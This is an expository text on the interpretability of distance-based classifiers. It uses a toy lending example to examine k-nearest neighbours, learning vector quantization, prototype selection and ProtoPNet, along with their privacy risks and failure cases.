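The first list of neighbours fully explains why the lender approved X. A loan officer could show X the five records, and X could check the distances with a calculator. But one more point of debt would overturn the vote, and nothing on the list suggests this. The 4 to 1 vote looks safe, and the list doesn't include F and H, who would decide the new vote.

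In k-nearest neighbours, changing an applicant's details can change which borrowers vote. Working out how such a change would affect the decision therefore also requires data on the borrowers who did not vote. In the linear model, the same two weights explain X's score and show how far X is from a refusal.

The list would be more useful if it also gave the distances from X to the third-closest repayer and the third-closest defaulter. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* that for odd k and two classes, only the (k + 1)/2-th closest case of each class matters. For k = 5 that is the third closest, because the first class to get three members among the neighbours wins. X's third-closest repayer is 2.83 away and the third-closest defaulter 4.12. With a debt of 5, these distances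 would be 3.61 and 3.16. The gap between them shows roughly how secure the decision is, but not which changes could reverse it. X's vote flips when debt rises above 4.75 or income falls below 5. At an income of exactly 5, C and G are equally close, so the outcome depends on how the lender breaks ties.

The choice of k can matter as much as the applicant's finances. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts it as an advantage of the method that users can see how a prediction changes with k. Here are the votes, with repayers first:

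| k | Vote on X | Vote if X's debt were 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0, repaid | 1–0, repaid |
| 3 | 3–0, repaid | 1–2, default |
| 5 | 4–1, repaid | 2–3, default |
| 7 | 4–3, repaid | 4–3, repaid |

An applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 5 therefore gets a loan if k is 1 or 7 but not if it is 3 or 5. In each case the list of neighbours correctly explains the decision, but not why the lender chose that k.

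### Surveying the stored cases

The k-nearest neighbours method is usually considered transparent locally but not globally. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) give the standard reason, which is that the method learns no global structure and so has no global weights to interpret.

That reason is not quite enough. The stored cases and the distance formula determine every decision, and with two features one can draw the whole division between approvals and refusals. For the lender's model with k = 5, a table of whole-number applicants does the same job. It gives the highest debt the model accepts at each income, counting the two tied votes as refusals:

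| Income | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest debt approved | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

An auditor can read this in a few seconds. The model mostly does what a lender would want, but it approves someone with no income and a debt of 1, because that person's five nearest neighbours include B (who has an income of 7), C and D. This approval would be hard to spot by looking at the eight records.

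The number of features and stored cases prevents global transparency more than the lack of weights does. Nobody can draw how a k-nearest neighbours model divides a 20-feature space into classes. An auditor can read the weights of a linear model, but a neighbour model has no description shorter than its stored records.

### When the neighbours explain little

The claim that k-nearest neighbours is locally transparent also has exceptions, such as when k is very large. If 501 neighbours split 260 to 241 between two classes, no single record makes much difference to the prediction.

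The distance formula can also hide what determined the decision. Suppose the lender recorded income on a scale from 0 to 100 and left debt on its scale from 0 to 10. Unlike in an ordinary linear model, this would change the predictions, because differences in income would now count ten times as much. X's neighbours would be C, B, E, H and either A or D, whatever X's debt was. They would vote 3 to 2 for repayment, so the lender would approve X even with a debt of 10. X would see the incomes and debts of five borrowers and might reasonably assume that debt had affected the decision. To follow the prediction, X needs the distance formula as well as the records.

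The third problem is the number of features. Mesinovic and colleagues note that people explain a prediction by looking for patterns that the neighbours share, which is impossible when each case has very many features. Five hospital patients with 300 measurements each give 1,500 numbers, most of which may have had no effect on which patients were chosen as neighbours.

Images are a partial exception because people can compare two pictures at a glance, but they may see that two images are alike without knowing which differences would have mattered. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, give an example from handwritten digits. Their classifier used k = 1 and stored only images of 4s and 9s, each made of 784 black or white pixels. It recognised a new 4 correctly because the nearest stored image was a 4. They then searched for the smallest change that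 would make the classifier label the image a 9 and found that changing 13 pixels was enough, which shows how close the image was to being misclassified.

### How hard it is to find the features that matter

Barceló and colleagues studied when a computer can find explanations of this kind efficiently. They considered counterfactuals, like the altered 4, and sufficient reasons. For X with k = 5, neither income nor debt alone is a sufficient reason, since changing the other can flip the vote. In the table, "hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

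| Distance | Small change that flips the prediction | Sufficient reason with nothing unnecessary | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | Quick for any fixed k | Quick for any fixed k | Hard |
| City-block (the sum of the differences) | Hard | Quick for k = 1, hard for k = 3 or more | Hard |
| Number of yes/no features that differ | Hard | Quick for k = 1, hard for k = 3 or more | Hard |

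Straight-line distance is easier because the points closer to one borrower than to another lie on one side of a straight line. An applicant is closer to B than to E, for example, exactly when

2 × income − 3 × debt > −4.5.

When k is 5, the model would refuse X only if three defaulters were closer to X than two of the four repayers were. There are 4 ways to choose the defaulters and 6 to choose the repayers, which makes 24 combinations. Each combination defines a region with straight edges, and standard software can find the point in that region nearest to X.

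The nearest point of all is at an income of about 6.17 and a debt of about 4.67, so the smallest change that leads to a refusal includes a slight rise in income. The rise moves X away from D, who repaid, and towards H, who defaulted. As a result, the model approves someone with an income of 6 and a debt of 4.7 but refuses someone with an income of 6.2 and the same debt. The table of whole-number applicants does not show this.

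The number of combinations grows quickly with the data. With 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, k = 5 gives about 2.6 trillion. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent rises with k. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues prove that no algorithm is likely to avoid this rise in the exponent.

Under city-block distance, counterfactuals are hard to find even when k is 1 and the lender has stored only one repayer and one defaulter. The difficulty then comes from the number of features. Each change to a feature uses some of the permitted distance and moves the applicant closer to the other class, by amounts that vary between features. Choosing the best set of changes is like packing a knapsack with items of different weights and values, which is NP-hard.

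Checking a sufficient reason is much simpler when k is 1. To check whether X's debt of 4 is enough for an approval, the computer keeps the debt fixed and gives X the income of each defaulter in turn. With G's income of 2, X's nearest neighbour is G, so debt alone is not enough. If none of these incomes had changed the prediction, no other income could have, because copying a defaulter's income reduces X's distance to that defaulter by at least as much as its distance to anyone else. This shortcut fails when k is 3, because an applicant then has to be close to two defaulters at once for the prediction to change.

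Hard explanation problems are sometimes manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues ran general-purpose solvers on a 2020 laptop, using random data and images of digits. In their introduction, they report finding explanations in under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases, but their results section mentions only up to a thousand cases. For yes/no features, a solver for integer quadratic programs handled larger problems than one for logical formulas, but it used eight processor threads while the other used one. All the tests used k = 1, so they provide little evidence about a lender using k = 5.

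Deleting stored cases that never affect a prediction would speed up these searches. With k = 1, the lender could delete A and C without changing its decision on any applicant who scores between 0 and 10 on both scales. Barceló and colleagues suggest that deleting such cases also helps global interpretability, since it leaves fewer to examine. Replacing the stored cases with a few learned prototypes reduces the number further, but it can change some predictions.

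### Which features made two cases similar

Another approach gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, as contributions do in a linear model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) proposes a simple score for each feature, which is the applicant's average difference from the other class minus their average difference from the predicted class. X's income differs by 2.25 on average from the defaulters' and by 1.25 from the repayers', so income scores 1. Debt scores 0.75. Rescaling turns these scores into 0.8 and 0.6, which suggests that income mattered slightly more.

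These scores use all eight borrowers, while the model used five. If X's debt were 5, the averages would put X slightly closer to the repayers, but the model would predict default. The scores are therefore a post-hoc explanation that can conflict with the vote.

Bley and colleagues stay closer to the model by rewriting it as a small neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. For each pair of a repayer and a defaulter, the network calculates the squared distance to the defaulter minus the squared distance to the repayer. It then picks out the pair that decides the vote, which for X consists of the third-closest repayer and the third-closest defaulter. The result is 17 − 8 = 9, and one can divide it by feature. A and D tie for the repayer's place and give the same figures, but G and H tie for the defaulter's place and give very different ones:

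| Defaulter in the pair | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | +12 | −3 | 9 |
| H | −3 | +12 | 9 |

Depending on how the tie is broken, X's approval is due either to income or to debt. Bley and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over several cases around the deciding ones. Averaging over G and H gives 4.5 for each feature, which seems fair. The rewritten model is exact, but the division of credit still depends partly on how many cases the developer includes and what reference point they measure from.

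The method was tested by removing features in order of their estimated importance and measuring how soon the prediction changed. It did better than common methods that treat the model as a black box and took only about as long as two ordinary predictions.

A third option is to make feature weights part of the distance itself. Large margin nearest neighbour learning (LMNN) learns one distance for the whole model, which moves cases with different labels out of each other's neighbourhoods. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2021), in *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, instead learn separate weights for every stored case. The distance from borrower B to an applicant becomes

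w₁ × (difference in income)² + w₂ × (difference in debt)²,

where w₁ and w₂ belong to B alone. If a neighbour has the same label as the case in training, the method puts more weight on features where the two agree. If the labels differ, it puts more weight on features where they disagree. In a prediction, closer neighbours get a stronger vote.

Suppose B ends up with weights of 0.2 for income and 1.8 for debt. X differs from B by one point of income and has the same debt, so the distance is 0.2. If X had B's income but a debt one point higher, the distance would be 1.8. The lender can tell X that B counted as similar mainly because their debts match. This is a better explanation than B's record alone, and it comes from the model's own calculation.

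With k fixed at 5, Göpfert and colleagues' method was more accurate than plain nearest neighbours on 13 of 14 datasets. It beat LMNN on seven, tied on six after rounding and lost on one. The largest gain was on radar signals from the ionosphere, where its accuracy was 90%, compared with 77% for plain nearest neighbours and 79% for LMNN. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known right answers to compare the local weights with. They also don't recommend the method for very large datasets, because the usual shortcuts for finding neighbours don't work with it.

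Local weights make the whole model harder to survey. A lender with a million past borrowers and 40 features would have 40 million weights on top of its records. A single learned distance with one weight per feature would add only 40, and an auditor could read them much like the weights in a linear model. But a single distance would not show that debt matters more for comparisons with B than with G.

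### Showing other people's records

An explanation that lists neighbours reveals other people's finances to X. X learns that someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 7 defaulted. If X then asked about a debt of 5, the second list would add F and H, and X would have seen data on seven of the lender's eight borrowers.

Removing the names only partly solves the problem. Anyone who knows E's income and debt could submit an application with the same figures and get back E's record at a distance of zero, showing that E defaulted. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) describes a similar weakness in logistic regression when developers explain predictions by showing influential training cases. An attacker who sees such a case knows for certain that it was in the training data, whereas most attacks of this kind only allow a good guess. Nearest neighbours is especially exposed because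 every stored case is its own nearest neighbour.

k-nearest neighbours models pose a privacy problem even before anyone asks for an explanation, because they contain training data by design. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes this. If the data are personal, storing or using the model counts as processing personal data, and passing it to another company counts as a transfer. The lender couldn't sell its neighbour model without handing over its customers' records, whereas selling a linear model would pass on only the weights. The harm also depends on whose records the model contains. If it was trained on people with HIV, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

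The lender could give applicants counterfactuals instead of records, for example by telling X that a debt of 5 would have led to a refusal. This is safer but still carries some privacy risk. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats counterfactuals as a kind of synthetic data, since both imitate real records, and shows that attacks on synthetic data also work on counterfactuals. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, scores for individual features can also reveal training cases, although less directly.

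The lender could also blur the records until several people fit each description. It could tell X that three borrowers with incomes of 6 to 8 and debts of 1 to 4 all repaid, which covers A, B and C without identifying any of them. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this kind of blurring on counterfactuals, with at least two people behind each description. The blurring usually protected sensitive details better, but it made the explanations much less valid. If the lender blurs the neighbours' records, X can no longer calculate the distances and has to trust the lender about who was close enough to vote.

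## Classifiers that use a few learned prototypes

The lender could keep a few prototypes, points that each stand for many borrowers, instead of keeping every record as k-nearest neighbours does. Each applicant would get the class of the nearest prototype. X would then have only one or two comparisons to check, and an auditor would have a short list to read.

### One average per class

The simplest prototypes are the class averages:

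| Prototype | Income | Debt | Squared distance from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.25² + 1.75² = 3.125 |
| Defaulted | 4.25 | 6 | 1.75² + 2² = 7.0625 |

X is nearer to the average repayer, so the lender approves the loan. To find the boundary, take any applicant's squared distance from the defaulted prototype and subtract the squared distance from the repaid one:

(income − 4.25)² + (debt − 6)² − (income − 6.25)² − (debt − 2.25)².

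The squares of income and debt cancel, which leaves

score = 4 × income − 7.5 × debt + 9.94.

The boundary is the straight line where this score is 0. Calafiore and Fracastoro (2019), in *Sparse ℓ1 and ℓ2 Center Classifiers*, show that the boundary is linear for any number of features, and that each feature's weight is twice the gap between the two averages for that feature. A classifier with one prototype per class is therefore linear, and people can read it like any other linear classifier. X scores 3.94, of which income contributes 3 and debt 0.94, measured from the point halfway between the prototypes.

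The prototypes also show when an applicant is unlike anyone the lender has dealt with, which the weights don't. The model approves an applicant with no income and no debt, with a score of 9.94, which looks safe. But this applicant is 6.6 away from the repaid prototype, while none of the eight borrowers is more than 3.75 from the average of their own class.

This rule classifies all eight borrowers correctly, but averages can hide differences between the classes. If defaulters were mostly either very young or very old, both classes could have the same average age, and age would have no effect on the classification. The results also depend on the units, as they do for nearest neighbours. With income on a scale from 0 to 100, the model would misclassify D and H.

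Calafiore and Fracastoro shorten the model by keeping only the features with the largest gaps and giving both prototypes the same value on the rest. If the lender kept only one feature, it would be debt, and the rule would become "approve if debt is below 4.125", which misclassifies only G. They prove that this choice of features keeps the prototypes as close as possible to their own classes, but it may not give the fewest errors.

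With city-block distance, the best centres are medians and the boundary is no longer straight. The score is still a sum of one curve per feature, as on a scorecard. On the lender's data, the income curve rises between the two medians, 4 and 6.5, and is flat on either side.

### Learning vector quantization

Averaging takes no account of which borrowers the model gets wrong. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, moves the prototypes to improve the classification. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe a popular early version, LVQ2.1. The lender chooses how many prototypes each class gets and where they start, and then training repeats these steps:

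1. Take a past borrower x and find the two nearest prototypes. Go on only if one, w⁺, has the borrower's class and the other, w⁻, has a different class.
2. Check that the borrower is near the boundary. With a typical setting, the shorter of the two distances must be more than two-thirds of the longer.
3. Move w⁺ a small fraction ε of the way towards the borrower, and move w⁻ away by the same fraction of its distance:

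w⁺ becomes w⁺ + ε(x − w⁺)

w⁻ becomes w⁻ − ε(x − w⁻)

Training goes through the borrowers many times, with ε shrinking as it goes.

When the prototypes start at the class averages, only G is close enough to the boundary to move them. If ε is 0.1, the defaulted prototype moves from (4.25, 6) to (4.03, 5.7) and the repaid one from (6.25, 2.25) to (6.68, 2.18). G's score falls from −4.6 to −11.2, making G much more clearly a defaulter. X's score falls from 3.9 to 3.0, so X is still approved.

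The early versions were unstable and sensitive to where the prototypes started. Generalized LVQ replaced the hand-made rules with a quantity to minimise. For each borrower it calculates

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ and d⁻ are the squared distances to the nearest prototype of the right class and of a wrong class. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the model is right. With the class averages, A gets −0.81 and G only −0.14. Training passes these numbers through an S-shaped curve and moves the prototypes to reduce the total.

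After the prototypes move, a person can still follow a prediction by comparing two distances, but the prototypes mean something different. The repaid prototype now has a higher income than the average repayer, only because G's income is low. Nova and Estévez consider LVQ prototypes typical of their classes, but their tests suggest that typical positions don't always give the most accurate classifications. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, generalized LVQ had an error rate of 5.7% with three prototypes per class, and a version based on probabilities had 4.2%. They explain the difference by saying that the best prototypes there are not necessarily at the centres of their clusters.

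### Weights for features and for pairs of features

Plain LVQ, like class averages, is sensitive to the units in which features are measured. Relevance LVQ addresses this by learning a weight for each feature along with the prototypes. The weights enter the distance as they do in the nearest-neighbour method by Göpfert and colleagues, but all the prototypes share one set of weights.

After looking at a borrower, training changes a feature's weight in proportion to

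d⁺ × (difference from w⁻)² − d⁻ × (difference from w⁺)².

A feature's weight therefore rises when the borrower resembles the right prototype on that feature and differs from the wrong one. Training on G raises the weight on income, where G is nearer to the average defaulter, and lowers the weight on debt, where G is nearer to the average repayer.

For X, the weights show which differences from a prototype counted most. An auditor gets one more number per feature, but a large weight can mislead. With one prototype per class, a feature's effect on the score depends on its weight times the difference between the prototypes' values for that feature, so a heavily weighted feature has no effect if both prototypes have the same value for it.

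Matrix LVQ also learns a weight for each pair of features. Suppose training arrives at

squared distance = (difference in income)² − 2 × (difference in income) × (difference in debt) + (difference in debt)².

This subtracts one difference from the other and squares the result, so the model compares people only on income minus debt. That figure is 4 for the average repayer, −1.75 for the average defaulter and 2 for X, whom the lender approves. An applicant with an income of 9.25 and a debt of 5.25 would have a distance of zero from the repaid prototype, although both numbers are 3 points higher than the prototype's. Someone who saw the prototype without the pair weight would misjudge which applicants the model treats as similar to it.

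With many features, the matrix is hard to inspect as a whole. *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) describes how to restrict the matrix so that the model compares cases on only two or three combinations of features. One can then draw the prototypes and the boundaries between them. The picture shows the whole model, but each axis is a combination of features, and an auditor has to work out what that combination means.

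Some versions give every prototype its own weights. Nova and Estévez compared these on a dataset of image regions, with one prototype for each of seven classes:

| Weights | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| One set of feature weights | 8.8% |
| One matrix | 8.9% |
| Feature weights for each prototype | 5.3% |
| A matrix for each prototype | 3.6% |

The model in the last row still has seven prototypes, but with 16 features it would have 952 different weights. Its advantage over the models in the first three rows was not statistically significant. More weights can also reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Göpfert and colleagues, LVQ with a matrix for each prototype beat plain nearest neighbours on six datasets and lost on six. On a small wine dataset, its accuracy was only 63%, against 95% for nearest neighbours.

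Separate weights also make it harder to work out what would change a decision. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, find the smallest change by solving one optimization problem for each prototype of the desired class. If all prototypes share the same weights, the boundaries are straight and standard software solves these problems quickly. With the class averages as prototypes, the nearest point at which X's approval turns into a refusal has an income of 5.78 and a debt of 4.41. If prototypes have their own weights, the boundaries curve and the problems belong to a type that is NP-hard in general, though approximate methods worked well in the paper's experiments.

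A quickly computed answer can still be unrealistic. Artelt and Hammer asked what changes would make an LVQ model classify a particular house as worth less than $160,000. The answer was a larger house with a second floor five times the size of its first. They then required the second floor to be no larger than the first, and got a house with almost twice the original living area. That living area did not equal the sum of the floor areas, although it did in the real house.

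### Real borrowers as prototypes

A learned prototype may not resemble any real case. If half of the borrowers who repaid had low incomes and no debt, and the other half had high incomes and large debts, their average would not resemble any of them. The lender can instead select a few real borrowers as prototypes, which still keeps the list short.

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, draw a circle of fixed radius around each candidate. A good set of prototypes covers as many cases of its own class as possible, covers few cases of other classes and is small. They look for the set that minimises

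cases left uncovered + wrong coverings + λ × number of prototypes.

λ is usually tiny, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they add one prototype at a time, always the one that improves the total most. With a radius of 3.5, the lender would get:

| Step | Borrower added | Newly covered | Wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A, B, C, D | Nobody |
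| 2 | E | E, F, H | Nobody |
| 3 | F | G | Nobody |

F would work as well as E at step 2. Using these three borrowers as prototypes classifies all eight correctly. X is 3.00 from C and 3.16 from E, so the lender approves X by a small margin.

The choice of prototypes depends on the radius. At a radius of 2.5, only G's own circle covers G, and it also covers D, who repaid. Making G a prototype would cover one case correctly and one wrongly, so the method leaves G out, and the nearest remaining prototype is then a repayer. People whose cases are unusual for their class are the most likely to end up without a prototype.

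Bien and Tibshirani compared the images of handwritten digits they selected as prototypes with averages of clusters. The averages were blurred because each combined many images, while the selected images were sharp and more varied. Their most accurate model selected only 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, which people write in much the same way, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros.

Prototypes that are real people's records reveal those people's finances, though, just as lists of neighbours do. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, suggest generating artificial prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but this would bring back the problem of prototypes that don't correspond to any real person.

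### What a short list leaves out

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes can explain both single predictions and whole models. They are mostly right about single predictions, as long as the lender shows X both the nearest repayer prototype and the nearest defaulter prototype. "You resemble our typical repayer" gives only half of the reason for the approval, because the lender would have refused X if a defaulter prototype had been nearer.

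The global half is weaker. Here are two lists of prototypes, written as (income, debt):

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| First list | (6, 4) | (1, 4) and (6, 7) |
| Second list | (4, 5) | (3, 5) and (4, 6) |

Both lists approve exactly the applicants with an income above 3.5 and a debt below 5.5, so for whole numbers they make the same decisions as the lender's tree. Yet the first list seems to describe typical borrowers and the second a cluster of borderline ones. To see that the two are equivalent, an auditor has to find the line halfway between each repaid prototype and each defaulted one. That is easy with three prototypes and two features. With ten prototypes per class there are 100 such pairs, and the auditor would also have to work out which of the lines form part of the boundary.

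*Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) generalises the construction. Any convex region with N flat sides can be reproduced exactly with N + 1 prototypes: one inside the region, and one of the other class at its mirror image across each side. A short list of prototypes can therefore define a complicated shape, so the number of prototypes understates how hard the model is to survey. A reader can get through the list in a minute and still not know where the decisions change.

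Like neighbours, prototypes are hard to read when they have many features. *This part looks alike this* (2025) marks the features that matter most to the match between a case and its prototype. In its apple-quality example, it marks three of the seven features.

Karolczak and Stefanowski want to build prototypes from parts, such as "income between $15,000 and $25,000 and debt above $5,000", but they acknowledge that no general method for learning such parts from tables exists yet. Their example is hard to tell apart from the conditions of a rule, so it's not clear that people would find it more natural than a rule set. They also admit that the supposed mental benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in practice.

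All of this assumes that people can understand the features. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined TabICLv2, a large neural network that classifies rows of a table. Averaging the network's final internal representations of the rows in each class, then picking the class with the nearest average, recovered nearly all of its accuracy. This last step is as simple as the lender's, but nobody can interpret the numbers it compares.

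### How many prototypes accuracy requires

Bien and Tibshirani compared their method with LVQ and with one-nearest-neighbour classification, which keeps every training case. Each entry gives the test error and the number of prototypes, using straight-line distance:

| Dataset | Every case | Selected cases | LVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 28.9%, 512 | 24.2%, 12 | 25.0%, 29 |
| Heart | 21.1%, 180 | 21.1%, 6 | 15.6%, 12 |
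| Liver | 41.7%, 230 | 41.7%, 16 | 33.9%, 110 |
| Glass | 38.0%, 143 | 36.6%, 34 | 35.2%, 17 |
| Wine | 3.4%, 119 | 11.9%, 4 | 3.4%, 3 |
| Vowel | 2.8%, 352 | 2.8%, 352 | 24.4%, 138 |

For diabetes and heart disease, a dozen prototypes or fewer did at least as well as the full data. The test sets were small, so modest differences mean little. On wine, for example, the gap between 3.4% and 11.9% comes from five bottles. The vowel data are an exception, since the selection method kept every case and LVQ made far more errors with 138 prototypes. Palangetić and colleagues also found LVQ weak on vowels, where its balanced accuracy was 0.73 against 0.99 for k-nearest neighbours. On German credit data, which are closer to the lender's problem, LVQ scored slightly higher than k-nearest neighbours, at 0.70 against 0.69.

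On the digit images, Bien and Tibshirani's best model had an error of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% for keeping all 7,291 images, but it needed 3,372 prototypes. The first, an image of a 1, covered 986 images of its class, and every prototype after the first 458 covered only itself. The test error kept falling as the method added these 2,914 images, although they are stored cases rather than prototypes in any useful sense.

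### A small tree for each pair of prototypes

Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, use prototypes to divide the data into regions and small decision trees to classify the cases in each region. They group the cases of each class into ten clusters and take the centres as prototypes. For every training case, they find the nearest prototype of each class. Cases with the same pair of prototypes form a region, which contains part of the boundary between the classes. The method dissolves regions that have too few cases or are too dominated by one class, moves their cases to other regions, and trains a shallow tree in each region that remains. A new case is assigned to the pair of prototypes with the smallest sum of squared distances to it, and that region's tree classifies it.

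They compared this with a single tree of similar accuracy on six datasets. The last column multiplies the average number of leaves per region by the number of regions:

| Dataset | Single tree: accuracy | Depth | Leaves | Pairs: accuracy | Depth | Leaves in all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codrna | 95.5% | 9.9 | 882 | 95.1% | 4 | 501 |
| electricity | 83.8% | 9.5 | 550 | 83.7% | 5 | 655 |
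| covtype | 81.3% | 9.7 | 691 | 81.2% | 5 | 322 |
| banana | 88.8% | 8.9 | 237 | 88.8% | 3 | 44 |
| ring | 85.1% | 8.6 | 185 | 84.3% | 6 | 332 |
| twonorm | 84.6% | 8.9 | 344 | 83.3% | 5 | 257 |

Blachnik and colleagues report that their method uses only 7 to 26 rules, compared with 185 to 882 for a single tree. The lower figures must be averages per region, because a model with 33 regions can't have only 15 leaves in total. Someone explaining one prediction can ignore the other regions, but an auditor has to consider them all. Across all regions, the method has fewer leaves than the single tree on four datasets and more on two.

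Local transparency improves, but comparing tree depths overstates the gain. A case passes through 3 to 6 tests instead of 9 or 10, but someone must first find its region by measuring its distance from up to 20 prototypes. On covtype, which has 54 features, that could mean squaring 1,080 differences before the first test. On banana, which has only two features, one can draw the six regions and see at once where a case belongs. The whole banana model is also less than a fifth of the size of the single tree.

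A tree is also not always the right model to simplify. Twonorm is an artificial dataset in which each class forms a round cloud. Both methods in the table misclassify about one in six of its cases. The best boundary between the two clouds is flat and halfway between their centres, so a classifier with two prototypes, the class averages, should classify about 98% of cases correctly.

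## Image networks that compare parts with prototypes

Prototypes can also be parts of photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares patches of a photograph, such as a bird's head, with patches of training photographs. They wrote that it has "a transparent reasoning process when making predictions", and several groups have since tested that claim.

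Their main dataset contains photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and roughly describes one patch.
2. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The model measures its squared distance d² from all 49 patch vectors, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest one.
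3. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score. The species with the highest score wins.

The formula for similarity is

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow gets 3.95 for the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.45 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

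The model has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

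Using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. ProtoPNet classified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the underlying network. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes, and for two of the six networks it was slightly higher. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

### An example with invented similarities

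Suppose a ProtoPNet knows only cardinals and blue jays and has two prototypes for each. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for cardinal | Weight for jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's head | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cardinal's wing | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Jay's head | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Jay's wing | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The scores are

cardinal = 5 + 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5

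jay = 1 + 2 − 2.5 − 1.5 = −1

so the model predicts a cardinal. Training starts with these weights and later pushes the negative ones towards 0, because the designers did not want the model to choose one species just because a bird looks unlike another. With weights of 0 instead of −0.5, the scores are 8 and 3.

*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. A person can confirm the first two from the example. The sum is as easy to check as a scorecard, and each prototype comes with a picture and the location of its best match in the photograph.

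Nobody can check why the cardinal's head got a 5, because that number comes from the distance between two vectors whose hundreds of entries have no known individual meaning. The inputs to the readable part of the model are therefore not understandable themselves. The labels "head" and "wing" are a reader's interpretation, since training produces only a vector and a picture. The "head" prototype might respond to the color red, the shape of the crest or something people don't notice. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, so the hardest step relies on a post-hoc explanation.

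ProtoPNet's explanation can also be incomplete, because it shows only a fixed number of the strongest matches. Suppose a viewer sees only the cardinal's head, with its similarity of 5. Another photograph could have the same best match but a similarity of 1 to the other cardinal prototype and 4 to each of the two jay prototypes. With negative weights of 0, the cardinal would score 6 and the jay 8, so the network would choose the jay.

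Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, with a similar example about penguins. They look for a sufficient reason stated in similarities between patches and prototypes rather than in pixels. Their method can save space by using known distances between prototypes. If a patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of prototype network. These explanations fix the problem of missing matches, but they take the similarities as given.

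### Small changes and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand ProtoPNet only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They designed an experiment to test each direction of this equivalence.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed photographs too slightly for people to notice and tried to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one case, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, and the model still predicted the right species. They then tried to move at least one of the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of them with one underlying network and 93% with another. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed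 images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

Such changes have to be made on purpose, so they are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. In a more realistic second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A developer could create the same pattern by accident when collecting images from different sources.

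| Underlying network | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy with no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Accuracy fell by almost half on the original photographs, as expected if the networks mostly failed on species whose training photographs were all compressed. The networks had apparently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. The explanations still showed matching parts of birds and did not indicate that compression mattered. Randomly compressing photographs of all species during training brought the two accuracies within two points of each other.

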